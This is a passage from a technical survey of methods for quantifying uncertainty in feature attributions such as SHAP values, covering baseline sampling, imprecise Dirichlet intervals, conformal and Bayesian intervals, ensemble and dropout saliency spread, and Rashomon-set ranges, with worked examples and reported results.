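They tested this on a version of California Housing with 13 binary features and a network with 13 hidden units. The one-time translation took 1.3 hours. Computing all SHAP values for 100 inputs then took 4.2 minutes, compared with 7.7 hours when they used only the network's outputs. Even at the faster speed, checking all 8,192 corners of a box would take nearly six hours per input. The translation can also grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the result does not show that the method is practical for larger networks.

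A different approach works for any model and any type of feature. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that a SHAP value under the marginal value function is the average of the SHAP values computed with each member of the population as the only baseline. A random sample of N baselines therefore gives an ordinary 95% confidence interval,

average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the single-baseline SHAP values) / √N.

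If the single-baseline values are themselves estimated by sampling feature orders, the same formula covers both sources of error, as long as the estimates are unbiased and the samples are independent.

Merrick and Taly applied it to boosted decision trees that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. With 100 baselines, the interval for the hour-of-day feature ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign of the attribution was unknown. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

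The narrower interval leaves out some information, because large positive and negative effects can cancel out in an average. The hour of the day had an average score of only 3, but its score was the largest of any feature in absolute value for more than 60% of the baselines.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, observed the same kind of sampling error in deep learning models trained on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. SHAP values and rankings changed when they drew a new random background set, but changed less when the sets were larger. The ranks of the most and least important features were more stable than those of features in the middle.

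The confidence interval assumes that the baselines are a random sample of the right population. If the population may have shifted, the same theorem gives a more cautious interval. If the population is an unknown mixture of a given set of baselines, the SHAP value is a weighted average of the single-baseline values, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. For max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), the baselines (0, 0), (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) give x1 SHAP values of 1/2, 3/4 and 0, so any mixture of them gives a value between 0 and 3/4. VeriSHAP can bound each single-baseline value for a small neural network, so sound intervals of this kind are also possible for such networks, but they will often be too wide to be useful if the baselines are diverse.

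### Imprecise SHAP

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the effect of background data from the effects of coalition sampling and model training, which also make SHAP values vary. Two methods derive intervals from limited training data without retraining the model. Both use the imprecise Dirichlet model, which estimates a probability from few observations. If k of n observations belong to a class, the Dirichlet model adds s imaginary observations whose class is unknown. The probability of the class then lies between k/(n + s), if none of the imaginary observations belong to it, and (k + s)/(n + s), if all of them do.

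Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021), in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, apply this idea to a classifier's predicted probabilities. They replace each probability p with the range from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε, where ε = s/(n + s) and n is the number of training examples. With ε = 0.15, a predicted probability of 0.6 becomes the range from 0.51 to 0.66.

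Their method explains the probabilities of all classes together, so it needs a new definition of a marginal contribution. Let P_S be the predicted distribution over classes for coalition S, P_N the prediction with all features present, and D a measure of distance. The contribution of feature i is

D(P_S, P_N) − D(P_{S∪{i}}, P_N),

or how much closer the feature brings the prediction to the final one. With the usual Shapley weights, the features' scores add up to the distance between the prediction with no features and the prediction with all of them.

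To get an interval, Utkin and colleagues find each coalition's lowest and highest contribution as all three distributions vary within their ranges, then add up the weighted results. This can make the interval too wide, because the final prediction P_N may take different values in different coalitions' calculations.

The known range of the total score helps narrow the intervals. A feature's score cannot exceed the highest possible total minus the lowest possible scores of the other features. Suppose two features have intervals of [0.1, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.5], and their total is at most 0.7. The first feature's score is then at most 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A similar rule can raise the lower bounds.

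D is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, chosen because it reduces the calculation to a set of linear programs. But this distance depends on the order in which the classes are listed. The distance between (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) is 0.2, but swapping the last two classes in both makes it 0.4. For classes with no natural order, such as types of glass, the scores therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

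Utkin and colleagues tested the method on random forests. For one example from Ecoli, a protein dataset, the ordinary scores ranked one feature first, but its interval lay entirely inside the runner-up's. They used ε = 0.15 in these comparisons, which is very cautious. For Seeds, another of their datasets, with 210 examples, this value corresponds to about 37 imaginary observations. Zhu and colleagues report that Walley, who introduced the imprecise Dirichlet model, recommended one or two, which would make ε less than 0.01.

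Imprecise SHAP needs only a model's predicted probabilities, so it can be used with neural networks, but the meaning of its intervals is less clear there. Utkin and colleagues point out that a forest's probabilities are based on counts of training examples, whereas a network's softmax outputs only behave like probabilities. The method also uses the same ε everywhere, so it widens a prediction in a region full of training data as much as one in a region with almost none. Because its scores are differences between distances, its intervals need not contain the model's ordinary SHAP values.

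### Virtual samples in a decision tree

Zhu and colleagues apply the imprecise Dirichlet model to each leaf of a decision tree, so the amount of data in a leaf does affect the interval's width. If 20 of the 60 training examples in a leaf belong to the target class, the leaf predicts a probability of 20/60. Adding one unlabelled virtual sample changes this to the interval [20/61, 21/61], or about 0.328 to 0.344. In general, m virtual samples in a leaf with N examples give an interval of width m/(N + m).

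The user chooses only the total number of virtual samples, s, and the method has to decide which leaves they fall into. With the tree's structure fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf probabilities. The pessimistic version finds the allocation that moves this sum furthest, separately for the lower and the upper bound:

1. Start with no virtual samples in any leaf.
2. For each leaf, compute how much further one more sample could move the SHAP value.
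3. Put the next sample in the leaf with the largest effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all s samples are placed.

This procedure finds the best allocation because each additional sample in a leaf has less effect than the one before. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a tree whose four leaves hold 60, 50, 30 and 50 examples. The procedure assigns three of six virtual samples to the first leaf, none to the second, one to the third and two to the fourth. Together, the six samples lower the SHAP value by up to 0.0575.

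The averaging version assigns the samples to leaves at random, for example in proportion to how many training examples each leaf holds. It still assumes the worst labels, but averages the resulting endpoints over all allocations. In the same example, the lower endpoint is 0.0558 below the original SHAP value. The averaging interval is never wider than the pessimistic one, but it is not a sound bound, because a particular allocation can push the SHAP value outside it.

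The choice between the pessimistic and averaging versions can affect whether the intervals settle the order of two features. Zhu and colleagues trained a tree on medical records to predict diabetes and explained its prediction for a patient without the disease, with s = 2. The two strongest features were blood glucose and body mass index, with absolute scores of 0.137 and 0.130. Their pessimistic intervals, [0.133, 0.141] and [0.122, 0.135], overlap, so they leave the order of the two features unsettled. The averaging intervals, [0.135, 0.138] and [0.128, 0.131], are separate and rank blood glucose first. Both versions place the two features clearly above age, which comes third.

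Requiring that two features' intervals not overlap before ranking them is again stricter than necessary. The difference between two SHAP values is also a weighted sum of leaf probabilities, so the same procedure could bound it directly and might determine the features' order even when their intervals overlap. Zhu and colleagues describe this test but leave it for future work.

For random forests, the procedure treats each tree separately, so it can combine leaves that no single input could reach at once. The pessimistic intervals may therefore be wider than necessary, but they still contain every possible value. The averaging version's intervals may not contain the exact result.

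### Virtual samples compared with retraining

The intervals do not measure ordinary sampling error, which is usually much larger than the effect of one or two virtual samples. The table compares the two for a leaf where a third of the examples belong to the target class.

| Examples in the leaf | Width, 1 virtual sample | Width, 2 virtual samples | Width of a 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
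| 15 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.24 |
| 600 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.08 |

The gap grows with the size of the leaf, because the virtual-sample interval shrinks as 1/N and the confidence interval shrinks only as 1/√N. Matching the confidence interval for a leaf of 60 examples would take about 19 virtual samples.

Zhu and colleagues compared their pessimistic intervals with the effect of retraining. They trained 100 new models on random resamples of each training set and recorded the range of each feature's SHAP values. For every test example, they checked whether the features with the widest intervals were also those whose SHAP values varied most. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical.

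| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Ionosphere | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mortality | 0.55 | 0.90 |

For forests, the intervals are therefore a quick guide to which attributions would change most after retraining. They are a weaker guide for single trees, whose structure can change completely when the data change slightly. Part of the correlation may reflect how much the model uses each feature, since a feature it hardly uses will have a narrow interval and an attribution that varies little after retraining.

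A rank correlation also ignores the size of the intervals, so it can't show whether they are wide enough to contain the retrained models' SHAP values. The results were almost identical for one, two and three virtual samples, so this test doesn't help in choosing s. Zhu and colleagues suggest increasing s until the top features become uncertain for too many examples, and reporting the largest s at which the ranking still holds. That value describes how stable the ranking is, but it doesn't establish how large an s the amount of training data would justify.

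They also tested whether the intervals can expose features that only seem important. They generated data with five informative features and 45 uninformative ones, and scored each feature by whichever end of its interval was closer to zero. An informative feature outranked an uninformative one 83% of the time, compared with 82% for ordinary SHAP values, so the intervals added little. A method that used the examples left out of each tree's training reached 85%.

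Neural networks have no leaves and no counts of examples that could determine the width of such an interval. The linear part of the calculation does have a counterpart, because a network's class score before the softmax is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. If all earlier layers stay fixed, the score's SHAP values are linear in the last layer's weights. Given a range for each of those weights, one could bound the SHAP values in much the same way, although the SHAP values of the hidden units would be hard to compute exactly. But retraining changes the earlier layers too, and an interval computed with them fixed would miss the variation this causes.

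## Intervals for the best model when finite data leave it unknown

Retraining a network on new data changes its attributions, and any one version may differ from the best possible model. Marx et al. build intervals for the attributions of that best model, defined as the model in a chosen class with the lowest expected loss over the whole population. Finite data cannot identify this model, because a sample gives only an estimate of each model's expected loss.

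Marx et al. distinguish between auditing a model and using it for scientific inquiry, and intervals for the best model suit scientific inquiry better. A bank that has to justify a loan decision needs the attributions of the network it used, even if a better one exists. A chemist who trains a network to learn which properties make a material strong cares about the material rather than the particular network.

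The optimal model gives the true distribution of outcomes given the features only if the model class contains that distribution and only the true probabilities minimise the loss. If the class doesn't contain the true distribution, the target is the best approximation within the class.

### A set of plausible models

The frequentist version relies on uniform convergence. This means that, with probability at least 1 − α, every model's average loss on the training data is within ε of its expected loss. The margin ε shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the class. If the condition holds, then

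training loss of the optimal model ≤ lowest training loss in the class + 2ε.

The optimal model has the lowest expected loss, and its training loss is at most ε above that. Any other model's expected loss is at most ε above its own training loss. The optimal model's training loss is therefore within 2ε of the lowest training loss. All models within this margin form a set of plausible models, which contains the optimal one with probability at least 1 − α. The interval for a feature runs from its smallest to its largest attribution in this set. It resembles a range over a Rashomon set, except that the tolerance comes from the sample size rather than the user's judgement. All the intervals come from the same set, so they hold for every feature at once.

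Correlated features can make these intervals very wide. Suppose three features have mean 0 and variance 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.99, and the third is independent of both. The outcome is the first feature plus noise, so the true weights are (1, 0, 0). At the input (1, 1, 1), a linear model's SHAP values equal its weights. Moving the weight from the first feature to the second raises the expected squared error by only 0.02. If the tolerance is 0.02, the first feature's SHAP value can therefore lie between about 0 and 2, and the second's between about −1 and 1. The third feature's interval is much narrower, from about −0.14 to 0.14.

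The coverage guarantee requires independent examples from one population, a valid value for ε, and the exact smallest and largest attributions. Marx et al. also assume that the class contains the true model, but their proof uses only that the best model has the lowest expected loss in the class. The intervals therefore also cover the best model's attributions when the class is too simple to contain the true model.

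### Searching for the extremes with a neural network

For a neural network, finding the smallest attribution in the plausible set is a non-convex optimisation problem. Marx et al. replace it with a series of ordinary training runs, each of which minimises

λ × attribution + (1 − λ) × training loss

for a different λ between 0 and 1. A higher λ puts more pressure on the attribution and less on the fit. They discard the networks whose loss exceeds the limit and take the lowest remaining attribution as the lower endpoint. Reversing the sign of the attribution gives the upper endpoint. The attribution has to be differentiable, so that gradient descent can change it along with the loss.

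The resulting interval no longer has guaranteed coverage. Each network that stays within the loss limit has a plausible attribution, but the search may miss a network with a more extreme one, so the interval can be too narrow. Intervals from bound propagation can instead be too wide, but they never miss a possible value. Marx et al. acknowledge that their frequentist guarantee depends on exact solutions. Trying more values of λ helps only partly, because some combinations of loss and attribution don't minimise the weighted sum for any λ.

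The value of ε can also be too large for the intervals to be useful. Marx et al.'s formula for linear regression includes the term 3√(ln(1/α)/2n), which is 0.37 for 100 examples and α = 0.05. The tolerance is then at least 0.73, and even the independent feature in the example above could have any weight between −0.86 and 0.86. For large neural networks, standard values of ε are usually too large to rule out any model. Marx et al. tested the frequentist method only on linear regression.

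### Intervals from a prior over models

The other two methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible true models. The Bayesian method draws models from the posterior, which is the prior updated with the data, and computes each one's attribution. Suppose it draws 199 models and sorts their attributions. Given the data, the true model is distributed like one more draw, so its attribution is equally likely to fall into any of the 200 gaps below, between or above the sorted values. The interval from the 5th to the 195th value spans 190 of these gaps, so it contains the true model's attribution with probability 95%. This holds only if the prior is right and the draws come from the exact posterior, which takes too much computation to sample for neural networks.

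The conformal method avoids the posterior by measuring how badly training recovers known attributions:

1. Draw a network from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Use it to generate new labels for the real training inputs.
3. Train a second network on these labels.
4. Record the distance between the two networks' attributions.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, for example 100 times, and find the distance that about 95% of the cases stay within.
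6. Train a network on the real labels and report its attribution plus or minus that distance.

This procedure works with any training algorithm, because the simulated runs include the same optimisation errors as the real one. Imperfect training therefore widens the intervals but doesn't invalidate them. The guarantee is weaker than the Bayesian one because it holds only on average over truths drawn from the prior and the datasets they generate, so coverage can be lower for a particular truth or dataset.

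### Tests with a known truth

Marx et al. tested all three methods on linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They drew 100 sets of true weights from the prior and generated 100 examples from each. The baseline was a naive interval based on the explanations of many fitted models. The target coverage was 95%.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50.7% | 0.25 |
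| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95.0% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96.0% | 1.05 |

The naive intervals failed because all the fitted models can err in the same direction. In an illustration with true weights (1, 0, 0), the best-fitting models consistently underestimated the first feature's importance. This bias is unsurprising because Marx et al. fitted the models with ridge regression, which tends to spread weight across correlated features.

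They then generated the true weights from a distribution that differed from the prior. When that distribution had a mean of 1 instead of 0, Bayesian coverage fell to 75.1%, while conformal coverage rose to 98.7%. When it had half the prior's variance, Bayesian coverage was 96.0% and conformal coverage was 98.0%. Halving the variance is a mild test, because the true weights lay closer to the centre of the prior than the prior predicted.

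### Digits and tabular data

Marx et al. trained convolutional networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each time, they explained the same image of a "2" with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP values for neural networks, and computed a conformal interval for every pixel. The intervals narrowed quickly as the number of training images grew, and their width was negligible with 10,000 images.

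The true attributions are unknown here, so this experiment can't measure coverage. Marx et al. suggest that networks trained on MNIST may converge to similar solutions even with little data, but warn that the result may depend on the prior. They tried a Gaussian prior with the same variance for all weights, and another centred on a network partly trained on separate digits. The width of each interval shows how well training recovers the attributions of networks drawn from one of these priors. The real training labels determine the interval's centre but not its width, so unusually ambiguous labels would not widen it.

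Another reason to doubt that 10,000 images determine the attributions is that SHAP values depend on how a network responds to mixtures of images, most of which are not digits. The expected loss depends only on real digits, so several networks could all minimize it and still have different SHAP values.

Marx et al. also applied the conformal method to eight tabular datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. They measured a feature's importance by its mean absolute SHAP value. In a dataset on car fuel consumption, engine displacement, horsepower and weight had high importance and narrow intervals. In a protein dataset, the intervals supported no meaningful ranking, possibly because competing models relied on different features.

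They recommend the frequentist method for users who have no prior and can accept wide intervals, the Bayesian method where exact posterior sampling is possible, and the conformal method otherwise. For neural networks, that usually means the conformal method. They also caution that even the true model's attributions do not in general show what causes the outcome.

### Confidence intervals for an average SHAP value

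Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, estimate a similar quantity without a prior. They define SHAP values for the true regression function, which gives the average outcome for each combination of features, and construct confidence intervals for a feature's mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value in the population.

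Averaging the squared SHAP values of a trained model gives a biased estimate. If a SHAP value is 1 but the estimate is 1.1, the squared estimate is 1.21, an error of 0.21. Adding the correction 2 × 1.1 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.22 gives 0.99, which reduces the error to 0.01. In practice the true value is unknown, so the method replaces it with a noisy estimate based on one randomly drawn baseline. A second correction uses the differences between real outcomes and the model's predictions to offset the model's errors.

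The mean absolute SHAP value is harder to handle because the absolute value has a kink at zero, where this correction fails. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |u| with the smooth function |u| · tanh(β|u|), which approaches |u| as β grows. They increase β with the sample size, slowly enough to keep the corrections accurate.

The intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues are valid only asymptotically, meaning that their coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, whereas the guarantees of Marx et al. hold at any sample size. The SHAP estimates, which can come from a neural network, must also have an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size. Finally, SHAP values combine feature values from different cases, and these combinations must be possible in the population. If two features are always equal, for instance, no amount of data can show what would happen if they differed.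 Whitehouse and colleagues assume that this condition holds, but digit images would probably violate it.

### Ensembles, dropout and percentile maps

Most researchers who want to show the uncertainty of a saliency map, a heatmap of pixel attributions, use a simpler approach. They compute a map for each of several versions of a network and report the spread. There are several ways to obtain the versions:

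- A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting weights.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of units in one network each time it runs.
- DropConnect does the same with individual weights.
- Flipout draws the weights from a Gaussian distribution learned during training.
- A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of a network that is already trained.

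*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) turns the resulting distribution of heatmaps into a single map by taking a percentile at each pixel. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) calls the 95th-percentile map the "union" and the 5th-percentile map the "intersection", because the latter highlights pixels that are relevant in nearly all the heatmaps.

The band between two such maps is not a 95% interval for the optimal model. With an ensemble of five networks, the widest band runs from the lowest score to the highest. By the same counting argument as for posterior samples, it would contain a sixth network's score with probability 4/6, or 67%. That probability applies only to another network from the same training procedure. If all the networks share a bias, as in the naive method above, the band can miss the optimal model's attribution however many networks there are.

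*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two errors. At 95% confidence, the sampling error in the average of a score between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.14 for 100 sampled networks and 0.014 for 10,000. The other error is the distance between the approximate distribution of explanations and the one the exact posterior would give. Sampling more networks doesn't reduce it, and measuring it would require a good reference for the exact distribution.

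Dropout shows how large this second error can be. In a model that multiplies its input by a weight w, dropout removes the input with probability p and otherwise divides it by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. The gradient is therefore 0 with probability p and w/(1 − p) otherwise. Its standard deviation is w√(p/(1 − p)), which equals w/2 for p = 0.2. If w and p stay the same, this spread does not depend on the number of training examples.

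Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, observed a related failure in predictions. They trained small networks on a curve with a gap in the middle of the data. The uncertainty of Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks grew inside the gap, but dropout's uncertainty stayed nearly constant. Combining dropout networks trained from different random seeds produced a more sensible pattern, because their predictions differed most where there was no data.

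The choice of method also affects the spread in a realistic task. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, studied a network that recognises 15 types of disturbance in the voltage of a power grid. They measured how much the predictions of different versions of the network disagreed, where 0 means full agreement. Disagreement was 0.004 for an ensemble of five and 0.517 for a Laplace approximation over all weights, although both methods classified over 99% of signals correctly. A different rule for setting the width of the Gaussian raised 0.517 to 0.948. These numbers measure disagreement between predictions, but the same versions also produce the attribution maps.

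Because the signals were synthetic, the researchers knew where each disturbance was and could check whether the maps pointed to it. The original network placed 64.1% of its total attribution inside the disturbance. The 5th-percentile map raised this to 65.6% with the Laplace approximation and 66.7% with the ensemble. The Laplace approximation's average gain was small, but its effect varied widely by type of disturbance. The share grew from 43.7% to 62.7% for temporary rises in voltage and fell from 36.3% to 32.3% for temporary drops. The bands don't show whether an attribution is positive or negative, because the method takes absolute values and rescales each map before computing percentiles.

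Low spread can come from the attribution method itself. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, combined four of these uncertainty methods with several attribution methods. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals when passing backward through ReLUs, varied less than integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. They interpret the agreement as high confidence. But discarding negative signals may make different networks' maps look more alike, whether or not the maps are accurate.

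### Does uncertainty grow when a network knows less?

In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) propose two tests that don't require knowing the true attributions. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting near the input. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, so it can't learn anything that applies to new data. Both changes should increase the spread of the explanations.

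They ran the most complete comparison on California Housing, using a small network with three hidden layers of eight units.

| Uncertainty method | Guided backpropagation, random weights | Guided backpropagation, random labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| Dropout | passed | failed | failed | passed |
| Flipout | failed | failed | failed | passed |
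| DropConnect | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Only ensembles passed every test. For Flipout, the spread consistently fell as more weights became random. The paper's conclusion states that dropout also always passed, which contradicts its own results for this dataset.

On CIFAR10, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye tested only dropout, with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. They report that both combinations passed both tests, but they judged these cases by how much the maps changed, not by whether the spread grew. With integrated gradients, the example map of the spread became almost blank as the weights became random, suggesting that the uncertainty fell. Shuffling the labels left the spread maps for integrated gradients very similar to the originals (0.894, where 1 means identical).

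Ensembles have an advantage in the weight test, since networks with independently randomised weights are bound to disagree. Passing the test also doesn't show that the intervals are the right width. An ensemble whose intervals were ten times too narrow would still pass if they widened under randomisation. The simulated datasets of Marx et al. would allow a stricter test. One could draw a network from a prior, use it to label the data, train an ensemble on those labels, and count how often the ensemble's intervals contain the labelling network's attributions.

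## Ranges over all models that predict about equally well

Even with unlimited data, several models could predict almost as well as the best one while relying on different features. An interval for the best model alone leaves these alternatives out. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) instead look for the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models in a class that predict nearly as well as the best. More data make these endpoints easier to estimate but do not bring them together, because the width comes from real differences between good models.

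### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The best model in the class would be the ideal reference, but it is unknown, so Fisher and colleagues fix a reference in advance, for example by training it on separate data. For the same ε, the set around this reference contains the set around the best model, because the reference's expected loss is at least as high as the best model's.

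To measure how much a model depends on a feature, they swap the feature's values between cases, which breaks its link to the outcome. Model reliance is then

MR = expected loss after swapping / expected loss before swapping.

A model reliance of 1 means the model predicts equally well without the feature's information, and a value of 2 means its loss doubles. Unlike a SHAP value, model reliance concerns accuracy over a whole population rather than one prediction. It also works for a group of features if one swaps their values together.

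Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the models in the Rashomon set, which all predict about equally well. An upper end close to 1 means that none of these models relies much on the feature, while a lower end well above 1 means that all of them rely on it substantially.

### Two features that are near copies

Suppose x1 and x2 both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The outcome is their average plus noise with variance 0.1. The best linear model gives each feature a weight of 0.5 and has a mean squared error of 0.1. A model with weight w on x1 and 1 − w on x2 has an error of

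0.1 + 0.02(w − 0.5)².

Moving all the weight to one feature therefore raises the error to only 0.105. The table gives the ranges for x1 over all linear models within each tolerance. By symmetry, x2 has the same ranges.

| Tolerance ε, as a share of the lowest error | Weight on x1 | Reliance on x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.2% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.2 to 8.2 |
| 1% | 0.28 to 0.72 | 2.5 to 11.3 |
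| 5% | 0 to 1 | 1.0 to 20.0 |

At a tolerance of 5%, one good model doesn't use x1 at all and another uses only x1. The half-range of the weight is √(ε / (1 − ρ²)), where ε is the tolerance and ρ is the correlation. Quadrupling the tolerance therefore doubles the width of the range, and the width grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

The range also depends on the model class. If the class contains only models that give both features the same weight, reliance on x1 lies between 5.7 and 6.0 at the 5% tolerance. Adding models to a class never narrows the range if the loss limit stays the same.

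Every good model relies heavily on x1 and x2 as a pair, even though the range for each feature alone is wide. Swapping both features together between cases gives a range of 18.6 to 21.4 at the same tolerance. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which swaps x1 only between cases with the same value of x2. This measures what x1 adds beyond x2, and it ranges from 1.00 to 1.19 over the same set of models.

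### Outer bounds for simple model classes

A class such as linear regression usually contains infinitely many good models, so Fisher and colleagues do not examine them one by one but bound the range by minimising a combined loss. Choose a number γ ≥ 0, and let h be the smallest value of

γ × (loss before swapping) + (loss after swapping)

over the whole class. Any model whose ordinary loss is at most L then has a reliance of at least h/L − γ. To see why, note that the model's combined loss is at least h, and divide both sides by its ordinary loss. A search over γ tightens this bound, and a similar formula gives an upper bound on reliance.

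This is an outer range, meaning it contains the reliance of every good model. It remains valid if one replaces h with any smaller number, so a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum is enough. For linear regression and kernel regression, a more flexible method, a computer can find the exact minimum.

The calculation covers models that do well on the sample, and a further theorem extends it to the population. The theorem raises the tolerance by 2B√(ln(3/δ)/(2n)), where n is the sample size, δ is the allowed probability of failure at each end of the interval, and B is a limit on how much two models' losses can differ on a single case. It also adds a margin for error in the estimated reliance. With 1,000 cases, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the tolerance rises by 0.09, which is 18 times the largest tolerance in the table. Fisher and colleagues find such intervals impractically wide and use the bootstrap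 in their applications.

One application uses kernel models to predict the COMPAS scores of 3,373 defendants, with a tolerance of 10% of the cross-validated loss. COMPAS is a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

| Features swapped together | Range of reliance | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and type of charge | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

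Making race and sex uninformative raises the squared error of any good model in this class by at most 56%. Applying this limit to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some good model in the class relies on these features, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does. The upper limit of 3.61 is the highest reliance of any model in the class, good or bad, so it reflects the restrictions on the class, and COMPAS could exceed it.

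### Keeping only what all good models agree on

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, apply the same idea to attributions for a single prediction. They discard any statement that even one good model contradicts:

1. Check that all good models place the prediction on the same side of their average prediction.
2. Keep the features whose attribution has the same sign in every good model.
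3. Rank one of these features above another only if its attribution is at least as large, ignoring sign, in every good model.

The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs undecided. Step 3 finds the most extreme difference between two attributions, so it can rank two features even when their separate intervals overlap. In the near-copy example at (1, 1), the SHAP values equal the weights. With a tolerance of 1%, both values are certainly positive, but neither feature ranks above the other.

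Laberge and colleagues can run these checks exactly for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. In one case, they predicted the prices of 1,446 houses from 15 features and allowed errors up to 200 dollars above the minimum, a small margin for houses priced between about 50,000 and 500,000 dollars.

For the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, the good models' predictions ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars. In every good model, the poor quality of materials and the very small first floor lowered the predicted price, and no other feature ranked above these two. The missing garage had a clearly negative attribution in the best-fitting model but a positive one in some other good models, so the explanation omitted it. For the third most expensive house, quality ranked first in every good model. The three features below it, including a very large garage, were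 important but could not be ranked against one another.

Laberge and colleagues removed strongly correlated features before this test because they expected competing models to rely on different members of each correlated group. This made the remaining features easier to rank than usual.

They also found that a larger model class does not always produce more disagreement. Of the three classes they compared, the simplest lost agreement fastest as the tolerance grew. This is possible because they measured the tolerance from each class's own best fit. They suspect that the simplest class fitted the data worst, so the same margin included worse models.

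### Why sampled networks give only an inner range

The outer bound on reliance needs a guarantee that no model in the class has a combined loss below some value. Training a neural network cannot provide this guarantee, because it finds a network with a low loss but the true minimum may be lower. Fisher and colleagues called the calculation for neural networks an open problem, and Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, still describe the exact Rashomon set of a network as generally intractable.

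Researchers therefore train or construct many networks, keep those within the tolerance, and report the range of their attributions. Apart from errors in estimating the loss or the attributions, this is an inner range, meaning it lies inside the true one, because every value comes from a good model. Two networks with conflicting attributions are enough to prove that good models disagree, but agreement among the kept networks doesn't prove that all good models agree. Bound propagation over a box of weights can't prove this either, because good networks can lie far outside the box.

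Laberge and colleagues trained five networks on artificial data in which x1 and x2 played identical roles and had a correlation of 0.75. At an input where the two features had equal values, four of the networks ranked x2 above x1. The fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked x1 above x2. Without the fifth network, the ranking of x2 above x1 would have been unanimous. All five ranked both features above x3, but agreement among five networks is weaker evidence than a proof over a whole model class.

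Random forests pose a similar problem. Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that averages at least m of them, with m high enough to keep all these forests within the tolerance. They can compute the smallest and largest attributions over this collection exactly. But smaller forests may also predict well, so the collection is only part of the Rashomon set, and some of the agreement among its forests may not extend to the whole set.

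Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, avoid retraining. They keep one reference model fixed and transform its inputs. If the loss stays within the tolerance, the transformation and the reference model together count as another good model. The search uses ε-subgradients, a generalised form of the gradient that allows an error of up to ε. The method works with any type of reference model, including a network whose structure is unknown. It also wastes less effort than training from random weights, which often yields models outside the tolerance.

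Li and colleagues prove that the sampled set is a subset of the full one, so their ranges are also inner ranges. The choice of transformation can narrow them a lot. Suppose the reference in the near-copy example is the model that uses only x1. If the search rescales each feature separately, no model it finds will rely on x2, so the range for x2 stays at exactly 1, even though the true range runs up to 20.

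### How much training randomness matters

Apicella and colleagues measured how much attributions differ between networks with the same architecture and training data. They used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on three tabular datasets, and ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on two image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 100 networks that differed only in starting weights, 100 that differed only in the order of the training data, and 100 that differed only in which units dropout switched off. All three varied in a fourth group.

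They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best in the group, with tolerances ranging from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then compared pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, measuring the share of top features, such as the top 10%, that the two attribution maps had in common. If each map has 30 top features and 18 appear in both, the overlap is 60%.

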